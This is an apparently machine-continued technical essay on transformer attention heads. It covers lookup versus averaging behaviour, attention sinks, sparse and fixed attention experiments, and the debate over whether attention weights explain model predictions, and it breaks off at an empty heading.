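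An attention sink complicates the test. Suppose the sink has 90% of the weight and a value vector of zero, and one content token has the remaining 10%. The output is close to the sink's value, so the head passes the test as a lookup that returns zero. But everything the head adds to the residual stream comes from the content token, at a tenth of full strength. For a head like this, applying the bound to the distribution over content tokens and reporting the sink's weight separately is more informative.

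### Recovering an exact value from a soft result

An inexact output can still be enough if the values come from a small set, because a later layer only has to tell which member of the set the head retrieved. Hayakawa and Sato prove this for value vectors whose components are all −1, 0 or 1. If the top token has more than two thirds of the weight, a later layer can identify its value vector from the output.

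With a weight of w on the top token, the others can shift each component of the output by at most 1 − w. If the correct component is 0, the output lies between −(1 − w) and 1 − w. If it is 1, the output lies between 2w − 1 and 1. These ranges don't overlap as long as

1 − w < 2w − 1, or w > 2/3

At a weight of 0.8, a value of 0 produces an output between −0.2 and 0.2, and a value of 1 produces an output between 0.6 and 1. At a weight of 0.6, an output of 0.3 could come from either value.

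The same calculation works for any number m of evenly spaced values. Neighbouring ranges do not overlap if w > (m − 1)/m, so two possible values need a weight above one half, and 101 need a weight above 99%. In the earlier example, if 1 and −9 were the only possible values, an output of 0 would show that the most heavily weighted token had value 1, because with at least 90% of the weight on a token of value −9, the output could not rise above −8. If 0 were also a possible value, an output of 0 would be ambiguous.

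An MLP can turn the soft result into an exact one. MLPs often use the ReLU function, and the difference between two ReLUs makes a step:

f(y) = ReLU((y − 0.35) / 0.1) − ReLU((y − 0.45) / 0.1)

This function is 0 for every y up to 0.35 and 1 for every y from 0.45 upwards. At an attention weight of 0.8, it maps every output that should be 0 or 1 to exactly that value. A mirrored step handles −1. Hayakawa and Sato use such steps in a transformer that checks whether brackets match. One of its heads fetches the nearest opening bracket at the same depth, and the following MLP removes the softmax error while comparing the two bracket types.

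Other constructions work similarly. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces each hard-attention layer with two layers. The first has softmax attention and an MLP that removes errors of up to a quarter, and the second applies the original MLP. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) sharpens the head instead. If the smallest logit gap is known, one can scale up the query matrix until the gap reaches ln(8N), where N is the number of tokens. The other tokens together then have less than an eighth of the top-scoring token's weight, so that token has more than 8/9 of the total. With limited numerical precision, an even larger scaling factor makes the other weights round to exactly zero.

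No fixed construction of this kind works at every length without something extra. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) lists the options, including rounding, position encodings that grow without limit, and a temperature that changes with length. These papers choose the parameters by hand, so they show that a transformer can simulate hard attention with soft attention, but not that trained transformers do.

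### Heads that look up

Interpretability researchers have named several kinds of head after what they appear to fetch. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after "a b … a" it predicts "b". It usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token before it.

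Name-mover heads, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 in 2022, copy the name that should come next in a sentence. In "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben gave the keys to", they attend from the last word to "Anna". Retrieval heads copy a fact from a distant part of a long text. Wu and colleagues identify them by how often the token with the head's highest weight is the one the model writes next. This measure depends on which token has the highest weight, not on how large that weight is, so a retrieval head need not be a near-hard lookup.

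Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, measured attention weights in a small model that had to chain several lookups through pairs of symbols, as in "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?". The model had 24 layers with one head each and received 36 vectors per sequence. For each step of the circuit he found, Muşat recorded when the average weight on the relevant token first exceeded 0.5.

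An induction mechanism spanning layers 14 and 21 appeared abruptly after 450 passes through the training data. A head in layer 22 soon built on it to retrieve the next symbol, and heads in layers 23 and 24 followed. A weight of 0.5 only marks emergence, since it would allow an error of up to half of D. But the trained model reproduced the target vectors, whose components had a variance of 1, with a mean squared error of 0.031. It had no MLPs to correct the results, so either the weights rose well above 0.5 or the heads' errors largely cancelled.

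### Heads that average or count

For other tasks, a head has to use all the tokens. In Hayakawa and Sato's bracket checker, some heads attend equally to the whole text to compute the nesting depth. Each opening bracket has a value of 1, each closing bracket −1, and the start token 0. For a start token followed by "( (", the average value over the three tokens is 2/3, and the start token's attention weight is 1/3. Dividing the average by this weight gives the depth, 2.

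Such a head is as far from a lookup as possible. In a text of 1,000 tokens, turning one opening bracket into a closing one changes the average by only 0.002. But it changes the depth by 2, so later layers have to be sensitive to very small differences in the average.

This kind of counting needs the start token. *Everything in its right place* (Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas, 2026) points out that softmax attention without a sink can measure only what fraction of the text a token makes up, so three copies among 30 tokens give the same average as 30 copies among 300. In the paper's test, small networks learned to count copies of a token in short texts. When the texts grew, the softmax model's weight on the copies fell in inverse proportion to length.

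A sink can supply the missing reference. Suppose each copy's logit is 3 below the sink's and all other tokens have far lower logits. One copy then gets 4.7% of the weight, two together get 9.1%, and ten together get 33%, almost regardless of text length.

Arola-Fernández and colleagues mainly propose replacing softmax with what they call a radio head, which treats each token as an oscillator and the head as a receiver that tunes in to some of them. Their "one-token approximation" only simplifies the calculation of how strongly the receiver responds, so it has no bearing on how many tokens a softmax head reads. It replaces the context with one fictitious token that has the same combined effect, and the receiver then still assigns a separate weight to every real token. The approximation also becomes less accurate when the receiver responds strongly.

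### Does training drive heads to the two extremes?

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) gave an early reason to expect both kinds of head. Across 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, the parameter norm (the length of the vector containing all the parameters) grew with the square root of the number of training steps. The direction of this vector changed less and less.

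If a head's query and key matrices both grow as the square root of the number of training steps and keep their directions, doubling the number of steps doubles the logits. Merrill and colleagues prove that if all of a network's parameters grow without limit at the same rate, the network approaches a version of itself with saturated attention.

Multiplying all of a model's parameters by 1,000 and comparing the hidden states before and after shows how close the model already was to the large-parameter limit. In the final layer of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. In RoBERTa it was 0.94 in the second-to-last layer and 0.65 in the last. BERT's similarity was lower than that of the other models. Small language models with 38 million parameters reached 1.00.

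They then counted how many positions each head of the small models attended to after the multiplication. Most heads attended to either about one position or about 41, the average number available. The first group resembles a lookup, and the second resembles a plain average.

However, the method favours this result. Multiplying all the parameters by 1,000 turns almost any difference between logits into an all-or-nothing choice, so a head that weights ten tokens unequally would count as attending to one. The method is justified on the grounds that the small models' hidden states kept their direction, but each head's output could still have changed. The models were also tiny, and later designs such as query-key normalisation limit logit growth. The moderate logit spreads in the Gemma models suggest that many heads in larger models stay well short of saturation.

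### What if only the top tokens count?

A more direct test is to remove the low-weight tokens and see whether the model still works. If we keep only the k tokens with the highest weights and rescale those weights to sum to 1, the head's output changes by at most (1 − S) D, where S is the share of the weight those tokens held before rescaling. This follows by the same steps as the lookup bound. In most heads of one Llama model, 256 tokens hold 95% of the weight, so dropping the rest moves the output by at most 5% of the largest distance between values.

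Models can often perform well with far fewer keys. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* applied this restriction to three Llama models on multiple-choice benchmarks with about 1,000 tokens of context. All three matched the accuracy of full attention with 15 keys per query, and the most recent needed only 10. On a wider set of tests, including retrieval from texts of up to 128,000 tokens, keeping 2% of the input was enough to reach 95% of the usual performance.

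Deshmukh and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They computed the full attention weights and then kept only the highest ones, so the result is the best that any selection by weight could achieve. The first layer kept its full attention. Accuracy matched full attention with 2.5% of the tokens according to their text, but 5% according to the graph's caption.

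These results show that the models don't need a precise average over thousands of tokens for such tasks, but not that the heads perform lookups. A head that keeps 15 tokens can still average over them, although one is often the sink. The same k applies to every head, so a few broad heads could determine how many tokens the model needs, even if most of the others need only one or two. Benchmarks with short answers also may not require counting or averaging, and the models would probably fail under this restriction at a task that does, such as counting brackets.

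The 2% share also covers more tokens as the text gets longer, from 20 in a text of 1,000 tokens to 2,560 in a text of 128,000.

### Keeping only the sharp heads

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed heads rather than tokens. They studied three hybrid models, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini, which use attention in only some layers and compress the text into a running summary in the rest. Each model had to find a fact hidden in up to about 4,000 tokens of filler text. While it generated its answer, they kept the heads with the lowest attention entropy and set the outputs of the other heads to zero.

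RecurrentGemma-2B still found the fact with two of its ten heads per attention layer but failed with one. RecurrentGemma-9B, which has 16, lost accuracy gradually as heads were removed and failed completely with two. For Jamba, which has 32, the paper describes retrieval with five heads as near-perfect, but elsewhere reports a gradual decline below 27 heads and a sharp drop at six. Without attention, none of the models could retrieve the fact.

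Jamba scored six points lower than usual on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with five heads per layer, and about 42 points lower without attention. On GLUE, a set of easier language tasks, it did slightly worse with five heads than with none. A few sharp heads evidently provide much of what attention contributes to retrieval, but keeping the wrong heads can do more harm than removing all of them.

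This appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that high-entropy heads mattered most in Qwen3-0.6B. The difference probably comes from the models. In a hybrid model, other layers can take over much of the general processing, leaving attention to specialise in retrieval. In Qwen, many low-entropy heads attended to a sink or to neighbouring tokens.

A second experiment tests more directly whether a sharp choice is necessary. In RecurrentGemma-2B, Michalak and Abreu changed the weights on the tokens of the hidden fact while the model was writing its answer:

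| Attention during the answer | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Hidden fact removed | 3.7% |
| Only the hidden fact kept, original weights | 85.7% |
| Only the hidden fact kept, equal weights | 3.7% |

The last two rows give the hidden fact the same total weight in each head and differ only in how they divide that weight among its tokens. Dividing it equally lowered the score as much as removing the fact. That makes sense if the model copies the fact one token at a time, because an average over all the fact's tokens doesn't show which comes next. Removing the weight on the surrounding text raised the score, so including that text in the average hurt performance on this task. Both conclusions rest on one small model and 100 prompts.

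### Sharp heads with fixed patterns

Sharpness describes how a head divides its weight in one row. Whether the pattern depends on the content of the text is a separate matter, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Depends on position only | Depends on content |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Previous-token head | Induction head, name mover |
| Flat | Average over the whole text | Average over scattered relevant words |

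A previous-token head can give 99% of its weight to the preceding token in every text. Its output still varies because that token's value vector differs from text to text.

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) measures how much a head's weights depend on content by shuffling the tokens. A head is positional if its weights stay at the same positions after the shuffle, and symbolic if they move with the tokens. A head with perfectly even weights meets both definitions, since shuffling changes nothing. An untrained head, whose weights are nearly even, therefore scores high on both, and the scores separate only when the head begins to select some tokens over others.

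Models with 12 layers and one head per layer were trained on two kinds of puzzle. In the number puzzle, each number gives the distance to jump back, so "2" means the token two places earlier. In the letter puzzle, each pair of letters leads to an earlier pair that begins with the right letter. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number puzzle required both kinds of head, and the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones.

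The number puzzle also shows that a head can attend sharply without copying anything. In one case, the heads in layers 1 and 2 gave their highest weight to the correct token two places back but copied nothing, because that token was still a number. By layer 3, a letter had arrived at that position, and the model copied it. The attention pattern alone would have suggested a lookup in all three layers.

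Positional lookups are harder to extend to long texts. In the simplest construction by Urrutia and colleagues, all keys point the same way before the rotary encoding turns them, and the query points to where the key at the desired distance ends up. With n possible distances on one circle, at least two keys must be within an angle of 2π/n of each other. When the query points to one of them and its logit is A, the other's logit is lower by at most A(1 − cos(2π/n)). For n = 100 and A = 100, this gap is 0.2, so the correct token gets at most about 1.2 times the weight of the other. Real heads combine several rotation speeds, which eases the problem, but Urrutia and colleagues still found that both their own models and existing language models could solve the letter puzzle at substantially greater lengths than the number puzzle.

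### Replacing heads with fixed patterns

If a head's attention pattern barely depends on the text, it should be possible to compute the pattern once and reuse it. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, using a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Halfway through training, they chose the 36 heads whose attention weights varied least between texts and replaced their attention rows with the average rows. The value vectors still came from the current text. Training then continued as before.

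Perplexity rose by only 0.77% compared with ordinary attention. Fixing half of the heads raised it by 2.5%. In a model with one billion parameters, fixing a quarter of the heads raised it by 0.51%. Replacing a quarter of the heads after training, with no chance to adapt, raised perplexity much more, by 8.2%.

The heads they chose were mostly flat, with a higher normalised entropy than the other heads in the same layers (0.84 against 0.68) and less weight on the most recent 64 tokens (19% against 41%). But they acknowledge that their selection measure favours flat heads. For example, one head might give all its weight to the first token in half of the texts and to the second token in the other half. Another might spread its weight evenly over the first 50 of 100 tokens in half of the texts, and over the last 50 in the other half. Both patterns depend equally on the text, but the squared deviation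 from the average row is 0.5 for the first head and 0.01 for the second.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures relative rather than absolute differences between weights, is 0.69 for both. Li and colleagues also tried choosing heads by this measure, and perplexity rose more. In Qwen3-4B, without further training, accuracy was also lower on all five tasks. This is probably because a head's output depends on absolute weights, so doubling a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 hardly affects the output.

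The continued training makes it hard to establish whether a quarter of the heads are simple averages. When Li and colleagues fixed half of the heads, perplexity rose by 2.5%, compared with 3.0% when they removed the same heads and 3.6% when they fixed heads chosen at random. The rest of the model could evidently compensate for most of the loss in each case. When they fixed 25% of the heads, even random positional patterns did only slightly worse than the heads' own averages. The 8.2% increase without further training is therefore a better measure of how much the finished model relied on varying those weights.

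Fixed patterns can also support a lookup elsewhere in the model. Li and colleagues trained models to recall values paired with 8 keys, then tested them with 64 pairs in texts of the same length. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed answered 54% correctly, compared with 26% to 29% for ordinary attention and two versions with heads removed. On longer texts, however, the versions with heads removed did better than the one with fixed heads.

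### One head can do both

The same head can perform a lookup on one input and take an average on another, because its parameters are fixed but the logits depend on the text. Suppose that a head gives a logit of 10 to tokens that match its query and 0 to all others, in a row of 1,000 tokens without a sink:

| Matching tokens | Weight of each match | What the head outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The average of all 1,000 values |
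| One | 96% | Nearly the value of the match |
| Three | 33% | Nearly the average of three values |

In the first case, a head with an attention sink would usually output almost nothing instead of an average, as the Gemma head that responds to apostrophes does.

Adding competitors can cause the same change. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested attention layers that search for a combination of cards on a table. The best temperature for tables of 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs gave correct answers at all sizes tested, up to 364 cards. Zero temperature doesn't correct small errors in the scores. In 20 trained networks, these errors were 0.2% to 0.6% of the range of priorities, which is enough to reverse the order of two close competitors.

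In trained language models, the evidence for switching is less direct. Michalak and Abreu selected the sharpest heads anew as the model ran, so their result doesn't identify a permanent set of lookup heads. Urrutia and colleagues compute their scores separately for each prompt, so a head can be positional on one prompt and symbolic on another. The few heads that Merrill and colleagues found between their two groups could also be switching. They averaged the number of attended positions over 200 sentences, so a head that attends to one position in half the cases and all 41 in the rest would appear to attend to 21.

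## What can an attention pattern be taken to mean?

An attention pattern gives the proportions in which a head read from earlier positions. It doesn't show how much each token added to the output, what kind of information it added, or whether later layers used that information. How much one can infer from the weights alone depends on how they are distributed across positions.

### Three kinds of row

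When a head puts most of its weight on the attention sink, researchers usually infer that it is largely inactive at that query position. The inference holds only if the sink's value vector is short. Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and a head that gives such a sink 90% of its weight adds a nearly constant vector instead of almost nothing. The inference also applies only to that one query position. The Gemma head that responds to apostrophes attends to the start token at most positions and is active at the others.

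A row that is nearly one-hot on a content token is evidence that the head copies information from that token's position. Earlier layers may have added information from other words to the residual stream there, so the head may copy information about those words too. The value and output matrices can also transform the information, so the copy need not be literal.

When a head's weights are spread out, its output is a weighted average of many tokens' value vectors, and no single token is the source. If the five highest-weighted tokens in an attention row have 2% each and 450 others share the remaining 90%, a list of the top five would be accurate but would omit the tokens with most of the weight.

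### Weight is not contribution

All three inferences assume that weight roughly measures contribution. A token's contribution is its weight times its value vector, so a long value vector can make up for a small weight. Here is a made-up row:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| One content token | 0.08 | 3 | 0.24 |
| All others together | 0.02 | 1 each | at most 0.02 |

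The content token contributes nearly three times as much as the sink, with less than a tenth of the sink's weight. The head's output differs from the content token's contribution by at most 0.11, so the two point in mostly the same direction. The output is still small, since full weight on the content token would give a contribution of length 3. But most of the output comes from a token that would hardly be visible on a heat map of the weights.

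In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector instead of by its weight. They multiply the value vector by the output matrix first, because that matrix can stretch some vectors more than others. They tested this measure on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths before weighting was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, those lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so at equal weights one token could contribute about 13 times as much as another.

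For BERT's separator token, attention weight and the length of its value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two tend to cancel and the weights systematically overstate the separator's contribution. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so weight and length were almost unrelated. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to weight (0.06). BERT evidently reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which a map of the weights can't show.

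Translation offers a stricter test because human annotators can mark which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word with the German word that had the highest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

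The choice of which English word to match with each attention row made an even larger difference. When the decoder has just received "a" and is about to produce "student", heads in earlier layers attend to the German word for "a", and heads in later layers attend to the one for "student". The figures above match each row with the word received. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched it with the word about to be produced, the best error rates were 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with contributions. Assuming that a row explains the next word can therefore be a bigger mistake than ignoring the value vectors.

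### Refining the measure

Several heads in a layer can read from the same token, and their contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also add up the contributions that all heads in a layer take from one token before measuring the length of the sum.

Another refinement, which Brunner and colleagues called "effective attention" in 2020, removes the part of an attention row that has no effect on the output. Such a part must exist in long rows. For example, a head with 64-dimensional value vectors outputs 64 numbers, so keeping the output and the sum of the weights fixed imposes 65 conditions. In a row of 122 tokens, this leaves at least 57 independent ways to shift the weights slightly without changing the output. Kobayashi and colleagues object that the method's usefulness depends on input length, and that it considers only whether a weight cancels,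 not how much a token contributes.

Length also doesn't measure direction. Two contributions of length 0.24 that point in opposite directions add up to zero, although each would rank first in the row above. A long vector also has no effect on a later component that doesn't respond to its direction. Researchers can solve both problems by measuring each contribution along one direction of interest, such as the one that raises the logit of a particular output word.

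Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this for features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, finds such directions. If a source feature has direction f and strength a at the attended token, and a target feature has direction g and strength b at the query position, the head's part in linking them is

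contribution = w × a × b × (g · OV f)

where w is the attention weight and OV is the head's combined value and output matrix. The result has a sign, and it is zero if the head moves nothing that points towards the target feature, even at a weight of 1.

### The case against attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights explain before most language models were transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and keep one hidden state per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a classifier predicts from that average. Many papers had presented the weights as showing which words were responsible for the prediction.

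Jain and Wallace reasoned that such weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word and with the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. On IMDb movie reviews, the average rank correlation with the gradients was 0.37, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

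They also expected different weights to produce different predictions. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", with practically the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts, even where one word had a high weight. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words identify the patients who have it and changing the weights did change the prediction.

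Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder was the cause. Each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, so highlighting the word at its position can mislead. They also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth for importance, and that the attention layer itself might never produce the adversarial weights. They noted too that a rank correlation over all words includes the order of the irrelevant ones, so measuring agreement on the top few words might be better.

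### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial ones. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones for each text. This shows that other weights would give the same prediction, but it doesn't show that any trained model would use them. Alternatives are easy to find, because fixing the sum of the weights and the single-number prediction for a 179-word review still leaves about 177 directions in which the weights can move. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't become false because another one exists.

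Their first test replaced the learned weights with equal ones and retrained the model. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset and from 0.902 to 0.879 on movie reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." They dropped both news datasets from the remaining tests.

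Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. On short movie-review sentences (SST), the weights stayed similar. On records of patients without diabetes, they differed a lot between runs, which makes the divergence of Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights there less remarkable.

For a third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation, and imposed attention weights from elsewhere on it. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the classifier. "Adversary" in the table is a complete model that they trained to match the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

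| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier performed better with the original model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original's on every dataset except anemia. Learned weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task.

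Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models support Jain and Wallace more than the table suggests. On all four datasets, they found adversaries that classified as well as the original model but had different attention weights. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights was between 0.41 and 0.51, where the maximum is 0.69. On IMDb, one adversary reached 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905. So a trained model can make the same predictions with very different attention weights, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found this harder to achieve than the earlier search had implied.

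An adversary's weights may also fail as a guide and still accurately show how the adversary works. Its recurrent encoder could carry the information in "waste" to the position of "was", where the attention layer reads it. The weights would correctly identify the position the model used, but they would be useless to a classifier that sees only the word "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation has to do. Several explanations can coexist if they only have to be plausible, meaning that they make sense to a person. But a faithful explanation has to describe how the model reached its prediction, and they agree that the existence of adversarial attention patterns should make researchers cautious about using attention for that purpose.

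Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that the weights predict the importance of inputs only "noisily". Gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects of these changes better. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps increase people's trust in and reliance on a model. The maps were ineffective even on tasks where the weights correlated well with feature importance. This test measures how useful the maps are to people, so a map could fail it and still be faithful to the model.

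### Which of these findings depend on diffuse weights?

If a change moves a share t of the attention weight from some tokens to others, the output changes by at most t × D, where D is the largest distance between any two value vectors in the row. If 100 tokens each have between 0.9% and 1.1% of the weight, shuffling the weights moves at most 10% of the total. The prediction is then almost guaranteed to stay stable, so its stability isn't evidence that the choice of tokens doesn't matter. A low rank correlation is also unsurprising in such a row, because tiny differences determine the order of nearly equal weights.

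When one token has 99% of the weight, almost any shuffle moves nearly all of that weight to another token. Jain and Wallace found that many predictions barely changed under shuffling even in these peaked rows, so diffuse weights cannot explain their whole result. In those cases, the tokens' hidden states must have been similar in the features the classifier used. This is plausible for a recurrent encoder and fits the much higher correlations they found without a recurrent encoder.

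The type of prediction also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training failed to produce different attention distributions for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This failure doesn't prove that none exist, and the per-text search had found some. But a prediction with many possible answers constrains the weights more than a single yes-or-no score.

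These experiments used models with one attention layer, so their results don't transfer directly to a large language model, which has hundreds or thousands of heads. In such a model, changing one head may not change the prediction, because other heads compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to change a prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They attribute the difference to later heads that attend to a token only when an earlier head fails to.

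The exact weights can also matter. In one of the hybrid models that Michalak and Abreu studied, retrieval collapsed when they divided the weight equally among the tokens of the hidden fact. General claims that attention is or isn't an explanation therefore don't settle what a particular head's weights mean in a particular model.

### A sharp head can be irrelevant

Two heads in the first layer of the tabular model TabPFN-2.5 are equally selective, but only one of them has much effect on the predictions at that layer. The other head was not most important at the layer where it was sharpest. On the task of computing a × b + c, removing it had the largest effect at layer 13, where it changed the predictions by 0.015 standard deviations, although the head's attention was broadly distributed at most layers after the first.

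The important head shows the same mismatch. It was sharpest at layer 6 on both tasks that Gupta and colleagues tested, but removing it had the largest effect at the first layer on one task and at layer 16 on the other.

Low entropy did coincide with a large effect in activation patching, where researchers run the model on altered input, replace one component's output with its output from the original input, and measure how much of the original prediction returns. On the multiplication task, patching this head had the largest effect at layer 6, where it was sharpest. Removing a head tests whether the prediction depends on it, while patching tests whether the head's output can restore the prediction, so a claim that a head is important should name the intervention behind it. Two artificial datasets can't establish how often the two interventions give different results.

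### A sharp head can be wrong

A head can also strongly affect the output while attending to a token irrelevant to the task. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so nearly all were between −3 and 3. When a test sequence contained the number 70, almost all the attention weight went to it, and the model judged the whole sequence positive based on this number alone. The model could still classify the individual numbers correctly, so the necessary information was available.

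Their models represent a number as a fixed vector multiplied by that number, so the vector for 70 is far longer than any in training. The queries and keys computed from it produced a logit gap large enough to saturate the softmax. Naim and colleagues suggest that a gap of about 4 brings the top weight close to 1, but this holds only for short rows. If 10 other tokens have logits 4 below the top token's, the top token gets 85% of the weight, and if 39 do, it gets 58%. The logit for 70 must have been much more than 4 above the others.

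Raising the temperature to between 5 and 100 did not consistently improve results, so flattening the weights alone isn't a remedy. Naim and colleagues improved results in their small models by replacing the exponential function with one that grows more slowly and has a trainable shape. They describe saturation as a fundamental limitation of the architecture that persists at any scale. Their results are more mixed. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that they fine-tuned for the task handled large numbers well but failed on sequences longer than those in training.

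In this example, we can infer from the attention row that the head copies from the number 70, but not that 70 is the relevant number.

### Why did this token score highest?

Even a perfectly one-hot row doesn't show why the token won. The logit depends on the residual stream at two positions, and a head multiplies the two together through its query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues use this to split the logit. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and directions fᵢ, and the stream at the attended position is a sum of features with strengths bⱼ and directions gⱼ, then

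s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · QK gⱼ) + bias terms + error terms

Here QK is the combined query and key matrix, scaled by 1/√d. Each term is the part of the logit that comes from one pair of features. The error terms cover what the autoencoder did not capture.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attention pattern shows that some heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The decomposition shows that they do so both because "Sally" is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name in the keys of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

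A single attention weight can have several independent causes. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", some heads attend back to "Sue". They do so partly because "Sue" followed "Mary" before, and partly because both positions have features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Either match raises the attention logit by itself, so a head could still attend to "Sue" if only one were present.

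The decomposition explains logits rather than weights, which Kamath and colleagues name as a limitation. Suppose that "Sally" has a logit of 6, of which 4 comes from the match on aunts' names, and another token has a logit of 1. "Sally" then has 148 times the other token's weight. Without the match, its logit would be 2 and the ratio only 2.7. But if the other token's logit were −5, "Sally" would have about 1,100 times its weight even without the match. So whether a feature was decisive depends on the other tokens in the row.

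The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights, so one can decompose that difference to explain why a head gives more weight to one token than to the other. A long row requires many such comparisons, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones. Rotary position encoding also complicates the decomposition, because part of the logit then depends on distance rather than on any feature in the residual stream.

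Other methods do not train an autoencoder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces of a head's query-key space that encode a particular feature, and measures how much of the logit they leave unexplained. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also searches for low-dimensional features that earlier components write and that cause a head to attend to a token.

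### What did the head move?

Two heads can attend to the same token and move different information from it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another that does so when they don't. The first group passes on information that the property is plausible, and the second passes on information that the statement is discordant. On a heat map, both groups would appear as a link between the colour and "banana".

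They tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

A head can also match on one thing and move another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The match depends on the similar vowel sound, but the head moves only the information that a line break came next, which helps to predict another one. It would be a mistake to conclude from the attention weight that the head passes on a rhyme.

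### What was already stored at the position?

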